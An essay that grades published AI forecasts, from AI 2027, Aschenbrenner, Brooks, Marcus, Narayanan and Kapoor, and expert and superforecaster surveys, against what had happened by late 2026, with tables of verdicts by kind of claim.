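Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their own "China Wakes Up" chapter of AI 2027 in August 2026. They concluded that China hadn't woken up in the sense they had meant. They said they weren't experts on China but would probably have heard if the state had merged the country's AI projects. A small group of traders on Manifold had given only a 9% chance that China would nationalise AI research by late 2026.

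The estimate of computing power has held up better, though nobody knows the true figure well. In the story, China doubles its stock in a year, from 1.5 million to 3 million H100-equivalents:

- Smuggled Nvidia chips: 450,000
- Chips made by Huawei: 800,000
- Chips imported legally: 250,000

If 3 million chips are 12% of the world's total, the world has about 25 million. In August the authors still thought 12% was a reasonable estimate of China's share. The best public evidence is about single sites. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre in Horinger has roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, 7% as many as xAI's Colossus 2. This strongly suggests that no giant national data centre is close to completion, but China could still have 12% of the world's chips if they are spread over many sites.

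Chip smuggling into China also continues. AI Forecast Ledger cites Bloomberg reporting that at least two Chinese data centres have Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US hasn't approved for export to China.

Beijing treats AI as important, but it has other priorities. JPMorganChase describes the US as betting on the most capable models and China as betting on wide adoption, scale and AI in physical systems. China has discouraged imports of Nvidia's H200 to help Huawei, which makes little sense for a government that wants AGI as soon as possible. In October 2026 it also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*), which would protect the industry but not merge its companies.

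AI 2027's prediction of a Chinese merger in mid-2026 is better judged wrong for now, though one decision in Beijing could change that. There is little sign that China has started on a merger. Mid-2026 is 15 months after publication, so the merger would be due in December 2026 if events moved at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in March 2027 at 65%. But the pace multiplier is meant for things that are already moving, like revenue.

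In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner gave no date, but thought the US should expect a "full-throated Chinese AGI effort" once AI companies were worth trillions and AI was visibly automating software engineering. He thought China could then "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". He expected electricity to limit the biggest training clusters more than chips would, and noted that China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the US has in total. So far, chips have been the limit for China. It has plenty of power, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

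### Open models

Aschenbrenner expected open models, which anyone can download and run, to fall behind proprietary ones, which stay on their developers' servers. He argued that researchers had published nearly everything until a couple of years before the essay, so outsiders could keep up. By the time he wrote, the leading companies were keeping their methods secret, and he predicted "far more divergence ahead", with open models that "lag a couple years behind".

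In mid-2026 the best open models, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, were about three to six months behind the best proprietary models on common tests. Recorded Future (2025) had given the same range for Chinese models a year earlier. The gap had narrowed since Aschenbrenner wrote, when a Chinese model had only just matched GPT-4, more than a year after GPT-4's release. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a two-year lag corresponds to a 100-fold difference in effective compute, and a four-month lag to a difference of about 2.2-fold.

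Tests may make Chinese models seem closer to the leading American ones than they are. Kokotajlo and his colleagues pointed out that if the lag were four months, China would have had a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview by August, and they didn't think it had one. Even so, a lag of six to nine months is much shorter than two years.

People disagree about how the Chinese companies kept up. One explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Some of Aschenbrenner's readers argue that China has no frontier companies, only companies that copy the frontier, and that the huge sums investors put into proprietary models show that secrecy is still valuable. A grader who had marked his forecast wrong replied that distillation weakens the forecast further, because if rivals can cheaply copy a model by asking it questions, securing the weights delays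 them by only months. Chinese researchers have also made advances of their own, including designs from DeepSeek that Epoch AI regards as genuine innovations.

The grader is right about the forecast, which concerned the size of the gap, not who deserves credit for closing it. But if distillation is the main reason the gap is closing, American companies can widen it by keeping their best models private. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which will be a useful test of whether this works. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic also urged the US government to disrupt distillation, though it has a commercial reason to want that.

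Open models could also fade if China stops releasing them. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, leaders of Chinese AI companies said the government hadn't pressed them to close their models. But Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exporting the most advanced ones (Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026)). If it imposes those limits, Aschenbrenner's forecast could come true late and for a reason he didn't give.

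*AI 2027* did better in a single sentence. In its scenario, an open model matches or beats Agent-0, OpenBrain's public model from late 2025, in early 2026. That implies a lag of a few months, which is about what happened. The forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don't Include Open Source AI* criticizes such scenarios for leaving out open models. This isn't quite true of *AI 2027*, but the open model hardly affects the rest of its plot.

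### Stolen secrets and stolen weights

Aschenbrenner predicted in *Lock Down the Labs* (June 2024) that American companies would let "key AGI breakthroughs" reach the Chinese Communist Party within one to two years. That period ended in June 2026, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say whether he was right.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning about leaks in *Situational Awareness* is hard to check because it mostly concerned ideas. By his account, thousands of people at AI companies knew the important secrets, and one of them could explain a key method in an hour's call. A leak like that leaves no trace. *America's Superintelligence Project* calls all the leading American labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", but the public version is redacted, so readers can't fully check the claim.

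China's progress also doesn't settle whether American companies' secrets leaked. Aschenbrenner thought that these secrets, if well kept, would soon be worth as much to the companies as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. Their actual lead is much smaller than that, as he would expect if the secrets had leaked. But it would be just as small if Chinese companies had distilled American models, or if the secrets had never been worth that much.

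Situational Awareness's description of security in 2024 is easier to check, and it was sound. Google DeepMind rated its own security at level 0 on its scale of 0 to 4. Between 2022 and 2023, a Google engineer stole AI files by pasting them into Apple's Notes app and saving them as PDFs. He was caught only after other careless acts, such as starting a company in China.

*AI 2027* rates the security of its fictional AI company, OpenBrain, on a scale from the research organisation RAND. OpenBrain is at level 2 in early 2026, which protects it from low-priority attacks by capable hackers. By the middle of the year it reaches level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. This was too early. In August, Kokotajlo and his colleagues judged that OpenAI and Anthropic had not reached level 3, mainly because neither was secure against AI agents, though they allowed that protection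 of the model weights alone might be better.

AI 2027 sets the theft itself in February 2027, when Chinese spies take the weights of Agent-2. A model's weights fill several terabytes, so copying them is much easier to notice than a conversation. In the scenario, an AI that monitors network traffic spots the transfer, and the company tells the White House. No theft of a leading American model's weights is publicly known so far. But if one happened, the company and the government might keep it quiet, so even this forecast may be hard to grade on time.

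### Public opinion

Kokotajlo and his colleagues say their biggest predictive error was about public attention to AI. They had expected it to rise, but the survey they chose to measure it showed no increase by August 2026. They wondered whether they had picked a bad measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before.

The forecast failed on its own measure, but other polls suggest that Americans did care about AI. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC found that 64% of American adults held that view and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. These polls measure worry rather than attention, and someone can worry about AI while ranking prices or crime well above it.

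On 3 November 2026, voters also sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states (Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). Opponents of data centres talked more about electricity bills, water and air pollution than about losing their jobs, which is the public's main fear in *AI 2027*.

The annual State of AI Report also predicted an American backlash against data centres, which did become a campaign issue. State of AI Report's *Predictions* gives this forecast only partial credit because it also included an effect on the 2026 election results. The report's record over the years is 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

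*AI 2027* also includes a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington in late 2026, which could still happen in the few weeks left. Whether it does matters less than the votes, because a protest of that size can depend on one organiser or the weather.

### Why the political forecasts did worse

In its chapter on China, *AI 2027* was roughly right about computing power and model quality but wrongly predicted that China's leader would order a merger of AI companies. Computing power and model quality depend on the choices of many companies, whose mistakes partly cancel out, while the merger depended on one person's decision. If one of four equally large companies halves its spending, the total falls by only an eighth.

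Political decisions like these also have no trend line to extrapolate. No government had ever taken over an AGI project, so Aschenbrenner reasoned from Covid and the atomic bomb. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* objects that governments could control the bomb because it needed rare materials, while anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them endlessly. This is a stronger reason to doubt that a Project would succeed than to doubt that one would start.

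Situational Awareness and AI 2027 also assume that governments will eventually come to share their view of AI. Aschenbrenner wrote that the idea of a government project surprised his friends in San Francisco, but that they mostly found it obvious once they had thought about it. His friends were not a typical group. Officials in Washington and Beijing have watched the same progress and given priority to chip sales, domestic chipmakers or wide adoption. They may be mistaken, but more evidence won't necessarily change their minds.

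The political predictions in Situational Awareness and AI 2027 have a poor record so far, but few have reached their deadlines. The rest might do better. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. If they are right, officials will have much stronger evidence of AI's capabilities just as the remaining predictions fall due.

Political forecasts can also change what they predict. *America's Superintelligence Project* credits Aschenbrenner's essay with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream. If the US government starts one in 2028, he will have helped cause it. The title of a review by Richard Hanania, *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, raises the same possibility for China. Chinese-language coverage in the first days after *AI 2027* came out shows little sign of this. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI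 2027 Report* found that many of these reports left out the race with the US.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies used the idea of a race to resist regulation. In 2018, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition in America would mean falling behind China. Officials who now talk about a race may therefore be showing that the lobbying worked rather than that the forecast was right.

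A prediction can also fail because people heed it as a warning. If AI companies improve their security because of *Lock Down the Labs* and nobody steals their weights, a strict grader will record a miss. It makes sense to grade the date and event as written, but also to check whether anyone acted on the warning. Anthropic's delay, which Amodei justified partly by the need for better security, may be an early case.

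### Verdicts by kind of claim

| Kind | Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | *AI 2027*: China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power | Mid-2026 | Right, on its authors' rough estimate |
| Capability | *AI 2027*: the best Chinese models are about six months behind | Mid-2026 | Right |
| Capability | *AI 2027*: an open model matches the best public model of late 2025 | Early 2026 | Right |
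| Capability | Aschenbrenner: open models fall about two years behind | Mid-2026 | Wrong |
| Politics | Aschenbrenner: a government AGI project | End of 2028 | Not yet due |
| Politics | Aschenbrenner: an all-out Chinese AGI effort | None given | Not yet due |
| Politics | Aschenbrenner: key AGI breakthroughs leak to China | June 2026 | Too vague to grade |
| Politics | *AI 2027*: the Defense Department contracts directly with the leading AI company | Late 2026 | Too slow |
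| Politics | *AI 2027*: China starts to merge its AI research under the state | Mid-2026 | Wrong |
| Politics | *AI 2027*: the leading company reaches RAND's security level 3 | Mid-2026 | Too fast |
| Politics | *AI 2027*: public attention to AI rises on the chosen survey | Mid-2026 | Wrong |
| Politics | *AI 2027*: 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
| Politics | *AI 2027*: China steals the leading model's weights, and the White House tightens its grip | February 2027 | Not yet due |

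## Essays that forecast slow progress

While AI companies and scenario writers were predicting AGI within a few years, several well-known researchers argued that AI would arrive and spread much more slowly. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, mostly forecasts what machines will do in the physical world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, writes about the limits of neural networks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are best known for arguing that the economy will take decades to absorb AI.

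### Driverless cars and robots

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published tables of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and spaceflight, and promised to grade them every January until 2050. He labels predictions with a "No Earlier Than" date, a "By" date, or "Not In My Lifetime", which means not before 2050, when he will be 95. He never edits the original wording. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that he had done pretty well but had been "a little too optimistic".

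Brooks's forecasts about self-driving cars have been much more accurate than the car industry's. He keeps a list of twenty forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. Brooks predicted that driverless taxis wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo served five cities at the end of 2025 and planned to serve ten by the end of 2026, so it would have to add 40 more in 2027 to prove him wrong.

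His clearest miss was to predict that no driverless taxi service would let people choose where to get in and out, even in part of a major city, before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo already had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He doesn't accept that this makes him wrong, because people still help the cars remotely. The cars do sometimes depend on that help. During a power cut in December 2025, they sent so many requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights that staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

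But the staff advise the cars and don't steer them. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in the summer of 2026, Brooks also agreed to count services like Waymo's towards the 50 cities, which made that prediction less likely to come true. By the same standard, his 2032 date was about eight years too late.

His predictions about robots look more likely to hold. He wrote that before 2028 nobody would deploy a robot that could carry a parcel from a van to inside a front door, or one that could help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. In summer 2026, 18 months before the deadline, he declared both predictions correct because he knew of no convincing demonstration of either kind of robot.

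Brooks is also scornful of humanoid robots, and wrote in January that their makers hadn't demonstrated any practical work. That has begun to change. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* reported in November 2026 that a humanoid had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. However, this was a proof of concept in a factory, which is much tidier than a home. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company, Robust AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots.

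"No Earlier Than" dates are easy to get right, because a prediction that something won't happen before 2028 is correct if it happens in 2029, in 2090 or never. Brooks's "By" dates are riskier. He expected the popular press to be running stories by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over, but Brooks (2020) admitted that reporters weren't quite writing them yet. He also expected some major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and now thinks that prediction is in grave danger of being wrong. Nineteen of his predictions are still open, and none is due before 2030.

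### Language models and the limits of scaling

Brooks also predicted that AI's "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody would already have published papers about it. He counts this as correct because ChatGPT became popular in 2023 and the key paper on language models dates from 2017, though he admits he had no idea what the next big thing would be. The timing was good, but language models are deep learning, so a strict grader could mark the prediction wrong. In January 2020, a few months before GPT-3, he had called machine learning's achievements "rather pathetic compared to human performance".

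He still has a low opinion of language models. He thinks they learn which word is likely to come next, not facts about the world, and so produce something that sounds like an answer. When he asked ChatGPT for help programming Apple's chips, it gave him detailed instructions for using functions that didn't exist. He expects useful products to come from "boxing in" the models with other software that checks and limits them, and doubts that more training will necessarily help. He accepts that coding assistants have made real progress, but calls coding a narrow field.

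This explains why chatbots make things up, but it is little help in predicting how capable they can become. The mathematical proofs of 2026 support only the half of the argument about boxing in. Mathematicians could trust many of them quickly because a computer could check every step in a language called Lean. But a model had to find the proofs first, and it could do that only because its developers had trained it to be much better at mathematics.

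In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus argued more broadly that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", since larger models were becoming more fluent but not more truthful. AI companies were relying on scaling laws, which describe how steadily a model gets better at predicting text as it grows. Marcus objected that predicting words isn't the same as understanding them, and that the laws were only observations that might stop holding.

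He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, meaning explicit rules applied to variables, as in algebra or ordinary software. As evidence, he cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon for each playthrough. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by a score of 3 to 1.

If the "wall" meant that deep learning would soon stop improving, Marcus was wrong. GPT-4 came out a year later, and AI has kept improving quickly since. He later told Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’* that he meant something narrower, and that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. Marcus (2025) argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that companies had invested about half a trillion dollars in the idea that it would, and still had no AGI.

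The narrower claim about scaling has held up better. GPT-4.5 was much larger than its predecessors but disappointed many users, while training models to reason brought larger improvements. Nobody can test whether pure scaling would have been enough, because companies stopped relying on it. The argument about symbols is just as hard to settle. Reasoning models are still deep neural networks, but they write code and use tools such as Lean, so both Marcus and his opponents can cite them as evidence.

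### Marcus's yearly predictions

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus sorted his forecasts by confidence. A year later, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. Many were safe and would rate a 1 or 2 on Arb's difficulty scale. For example, he predicted that chatbots would still make things up, that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, and that few if any radiologists would lose their jobs to it.

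In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus challenged Elon Musk to bet on his forecast of smarter-than-human AI by the end of 2025, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk didn't respond, and Marcus would have won. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) had earlier challenged Musk to a $500,000 bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*.

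Marcus also predicted that companies would endlessly hype AI agents in 2025, but that the agents would be far from reliable outside narrow uses. This was more accurate than Sam Altman's suggestion that agents might materially change companies' output that year. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to pick an option from a drop-down menu. Programming was the main exception, and Marcus had allowed for exceptions in narrow uses.

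His forecasts about investors have been his least accurate. He doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, then admitted he had been "flat out wrong about investors" after it raised money at a valuation of over $150 billion. He later wrote that valuations of the major AI companies could well start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose by two thirds between April and October of that year.

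Marcus predicted for 2026 that people would remember 2025 as the year the bubble peaked. Anthropic's record stock market debut in November 2026 makes that look unlikely, though he had hedged by saying that valuations might rise before they fell. He was right that AI would become an issue in the 2026 midterm elections.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus's most useful forecast is a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he is more than 91% sure of winning.

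A panel of judges will decide. This is a rough estimate of where the tasks stand:

| Task | Done by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | Unclear |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it | Probably |
| Write obituaries as good as the New York Times's, with no invented facts | Unclear |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Close |
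| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Unclear |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | The length, yes; "bug-free" is unproven |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable, in mathematics |
| Turn written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Yes |

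In early September, Marcus (2026) put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, but that is now too low. The last task, as he and Brundage amended it, requires AI to convert 20 papers that rely on results already in formal libraries into code that a computer can check. About 45% of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

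In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* still favoured Marcus, giving him an 83% chance. Brundage wins only if AI does at least eight of the ten tasks, so if it can write neither a prize-worthy book nor a prize-worthy screenplay, it has to do everything else, including making the Nobel-calibre discovery. Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. But seven wouldn't be good evidence against it, because hardly any human could do eight.

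### The forecast about mathematics

Marcus's worst call was to dismiss as "pure fantasy" Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast that there would be world-class AI mathematicians within a year. Schmidt was right, and roughly on time. Ten months after his forecast, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the flow of fluids, followed in September, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

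When OpenAI released results on 372 problems in October, Marcus complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that the company had revealed almost nothing about its method or failure rate. He thought the system might be a real step towards AGI or only a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that wouldn't work outside mathematics. His uncertainty is reasonable, but Schmidt's forecast was only about mathematics.

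The computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticises sceptics who keep replacing one test with a harder one. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed to panic once AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. This criticism applies less to Marcus than to most sceptics, because he wrote down his ten tasks in advance.

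Mathematical ability doesn't immediately change the economy, though. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected practical uses to follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas.

### How quickly the economy absorbs AI

Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" is mainly about this delay. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world slowly. Researchers can improve a model in months, but then others must build products with it, and companies must reorganise their work around those products. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected AI's transformative economic effects to take decades.

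They also made riskier claims about capability. They thought there were few real-world mental tasks in which AI could far outperform people, as it does in chess. They predicted that it wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They gave no deadline for either prediction. Mathematics now looks like a large exception to the general claim, although it resembles chess in that a computer can check the answers.

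The official figures fit their view of the economy so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. But this is weak evidence, because AI is still involved in too little work to show up clearly. According to Todd, it assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If AI cut the time those tasks took by 30%, and they were typical in length:

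- Working time saved: 5.7% × 0.3 ≈ 1.7%
- Spread over the three years after ChatGPT came out: about 0.6 percentage points a year

An effect of that size could easily be hidden by normal fluctuations in productivity. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy in 2028 would also predict unremarkable figures for 2026.

Programming is a better test, because AI is already very good at it. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match.

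Bad code doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share the company later reversed didn't rise. Much of the gain probably disappears later, when people have to decide which products to release and persuade customers to use them. This is the kind of delay Narayanan and Kapoor described.

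The speed of adoption is the best evidence against these essays. Most forecasters had expected AI to assist with only 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and AI revenue has grown faster than even *AI 2027* predicted. The generative AI industry's annualised revenue was about $175 billion in June 2026, only about 0.15% of world output. If it tripled every year, it would pass 1% in less than two years and 10% in less than four. For the economic effects to take decades, that growth has to slow soon.

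In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that by "normal" they didn't mean mundane or predictable. That November, they and members of the *AI 2027* team wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI, if it came soon, would not be one. Slow adoption in 2026 is therefore consistent with both views. The views will diverge only if AI takes over AI research, which the *AI 2027* team now expects in 2027.

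### Verdicts by kind of claim

| Kind | Claim | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Brooks: the next big thing beyond deep learning emerges | 2023–2027 | Too vague to grade |
| Capability | Brooks: no driverless taxis with free choice of stops in a major city | Before 2032 | Too slow |
| Capability | Brooks: no robots that help elderly people with several physical tasks | Before 2028 | Not yet due |
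| Capability | Marcus: deep learning is close to a wall | 2022 | Wrong |
| Capability | Marcus: pure scaling won't lead to AGI | None given | Too vague to grade |
| Capability | Marcus: no AGI, and agents are unreliable outside narrow uses | End of 2025 | Right |
| Capability | Marcus: world-class AI mathematicians within a year are a fantasy | July 2026 | Wrong |
| Capability | Marcus: no AGI in 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
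| Capability | Narayanan and Kapoor: AI won't clearly beat trained people at forecasting or persuasion | None given | Not yet due |
| Economy | Brooks: driverless taxis don't reach 50 of the biggest US cities | Before 2028 | Not yet due |
| Economy | Marcus: AI companies' valuations could start to fall | 2025 | Wrong |
| Economy | Narayanan and Kapoor: transformative economic effects take decades | None given | Not yet due |
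| Politics | Marcus: AI becomes an issue in the US midterm elections | November 2026 | Right |

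## What surveys and forecasting panels predicted

In surveys and forecasting tournaments, hundreds of people answered the same questions, so their median answers give a baseline for judging the famous forecasts. Those forecasts came from scenario writers, company leaders and sceptics, who chose which questions to answer.

### Competition mathematics, 2021 to 2025

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prize money to forecasters on the platform Hypermind for predicting AI's test scores over the next four years. One test was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters' median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the best score was 50.3%, a level they hadn't expected until about 2025. Their forecast was closer on an image recognition test, where they expected 70.4% and the best model reached 66.6%.

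The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, is much harder. DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points in 2024, enough for silver, and 35 in 2025, enough for gold, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Several groups and individuals had estimated the probability that an AI would reach gold by 2025.

Some of the odds come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. The low spending estimates that Hadshar put into Cotra's model come from the same tournament. Other odds come from a debate in late 2021 between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky.

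| Forecaster | Chance of AI gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Experts, 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano, 2021 | Under 8% | Over 0.85 |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | Over 16% | Under 0.71 |

Yudkowsky came closest, but he also thought gold was unlikely. He gave it twice the probability Christiano did, and a single event is weak evidence about whose general view of AI is better. Christiano had also put the chance that AI would solve the contest's hardest problem by 2025 below 4%, and no system did. In July 2026, several systems got full marks.

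Forecasts made closer to the date were more accurate. After OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, traders on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance at 45%.

In 2020 the researcher Christian Szegedy made a more accurate forecast than nearly everyone else, using a much cruder method. He noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they should overtake people at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that mathematicians took this for a joke because it rested on two data points, and that it now looks conservative.

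### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

In 2025, the tournament's organisers checked the first 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across the Olympiad and three language-model benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts 24.6%. The same improvement in language models underlies all four results, so the forecasting errors aren't independent.

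The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Participants also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the "current trend continues" rule.

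Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with people's beliefs about the risk of human extinction, so short-range scores are little help in deciding whose view of the distant future to trust.

### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a site that explains AI through demonstrations, surveyed 421 people about AI in 2025 between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Most respondents came through the site's newsletter or its posts on X, and they weren't typical of AI researchers or the public. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Their outlook was close to that of *AI 2027*.

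Epoch AI went through the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
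| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The survey's forecast for FrontierMath looks more accurate than it was because OpenAI announced its model o3, which scored 24%, while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that the median forecast made before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024. Later forecasts were much higher.

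Some respondents judged Cybench to be hard without extrapolating from its past scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

The respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for biological, chemical and similar weapons from medium to high, and it did. They correctly expected it to raise its levels for hacking (60%) and for models acting autonomously (65%). OpenAI made all three decisions partly as a precaution.

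Respondents made their largest error on revenue, partly because the survey gave them a starting figure that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought the correct figure to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold. Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of the 421 respondents, forecast about $17 billion.

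People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. This is consistent with the 2022 tournament and with Cotra's own record. Her forecasts for a single year have been far better than her 2050 median for transformative AI now looks.

### Forecasts for 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks new questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from AI companies. The panel also has 60 superforecasters. Some of them earned that title in a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Members of the public answer the same questions.

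Several of its forecasts for the end of 2026 were out of date within months or weeks:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hardest programming problems | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
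| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | Over $100 billion by July 2026 |

The miss on LiveCodeBench Pro is the most striking. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* points out that this was also the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030. But a reader noticed that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. The forecast of 14% therefore amounted to about two problems, and the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest. The forecast was still clearly too low, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

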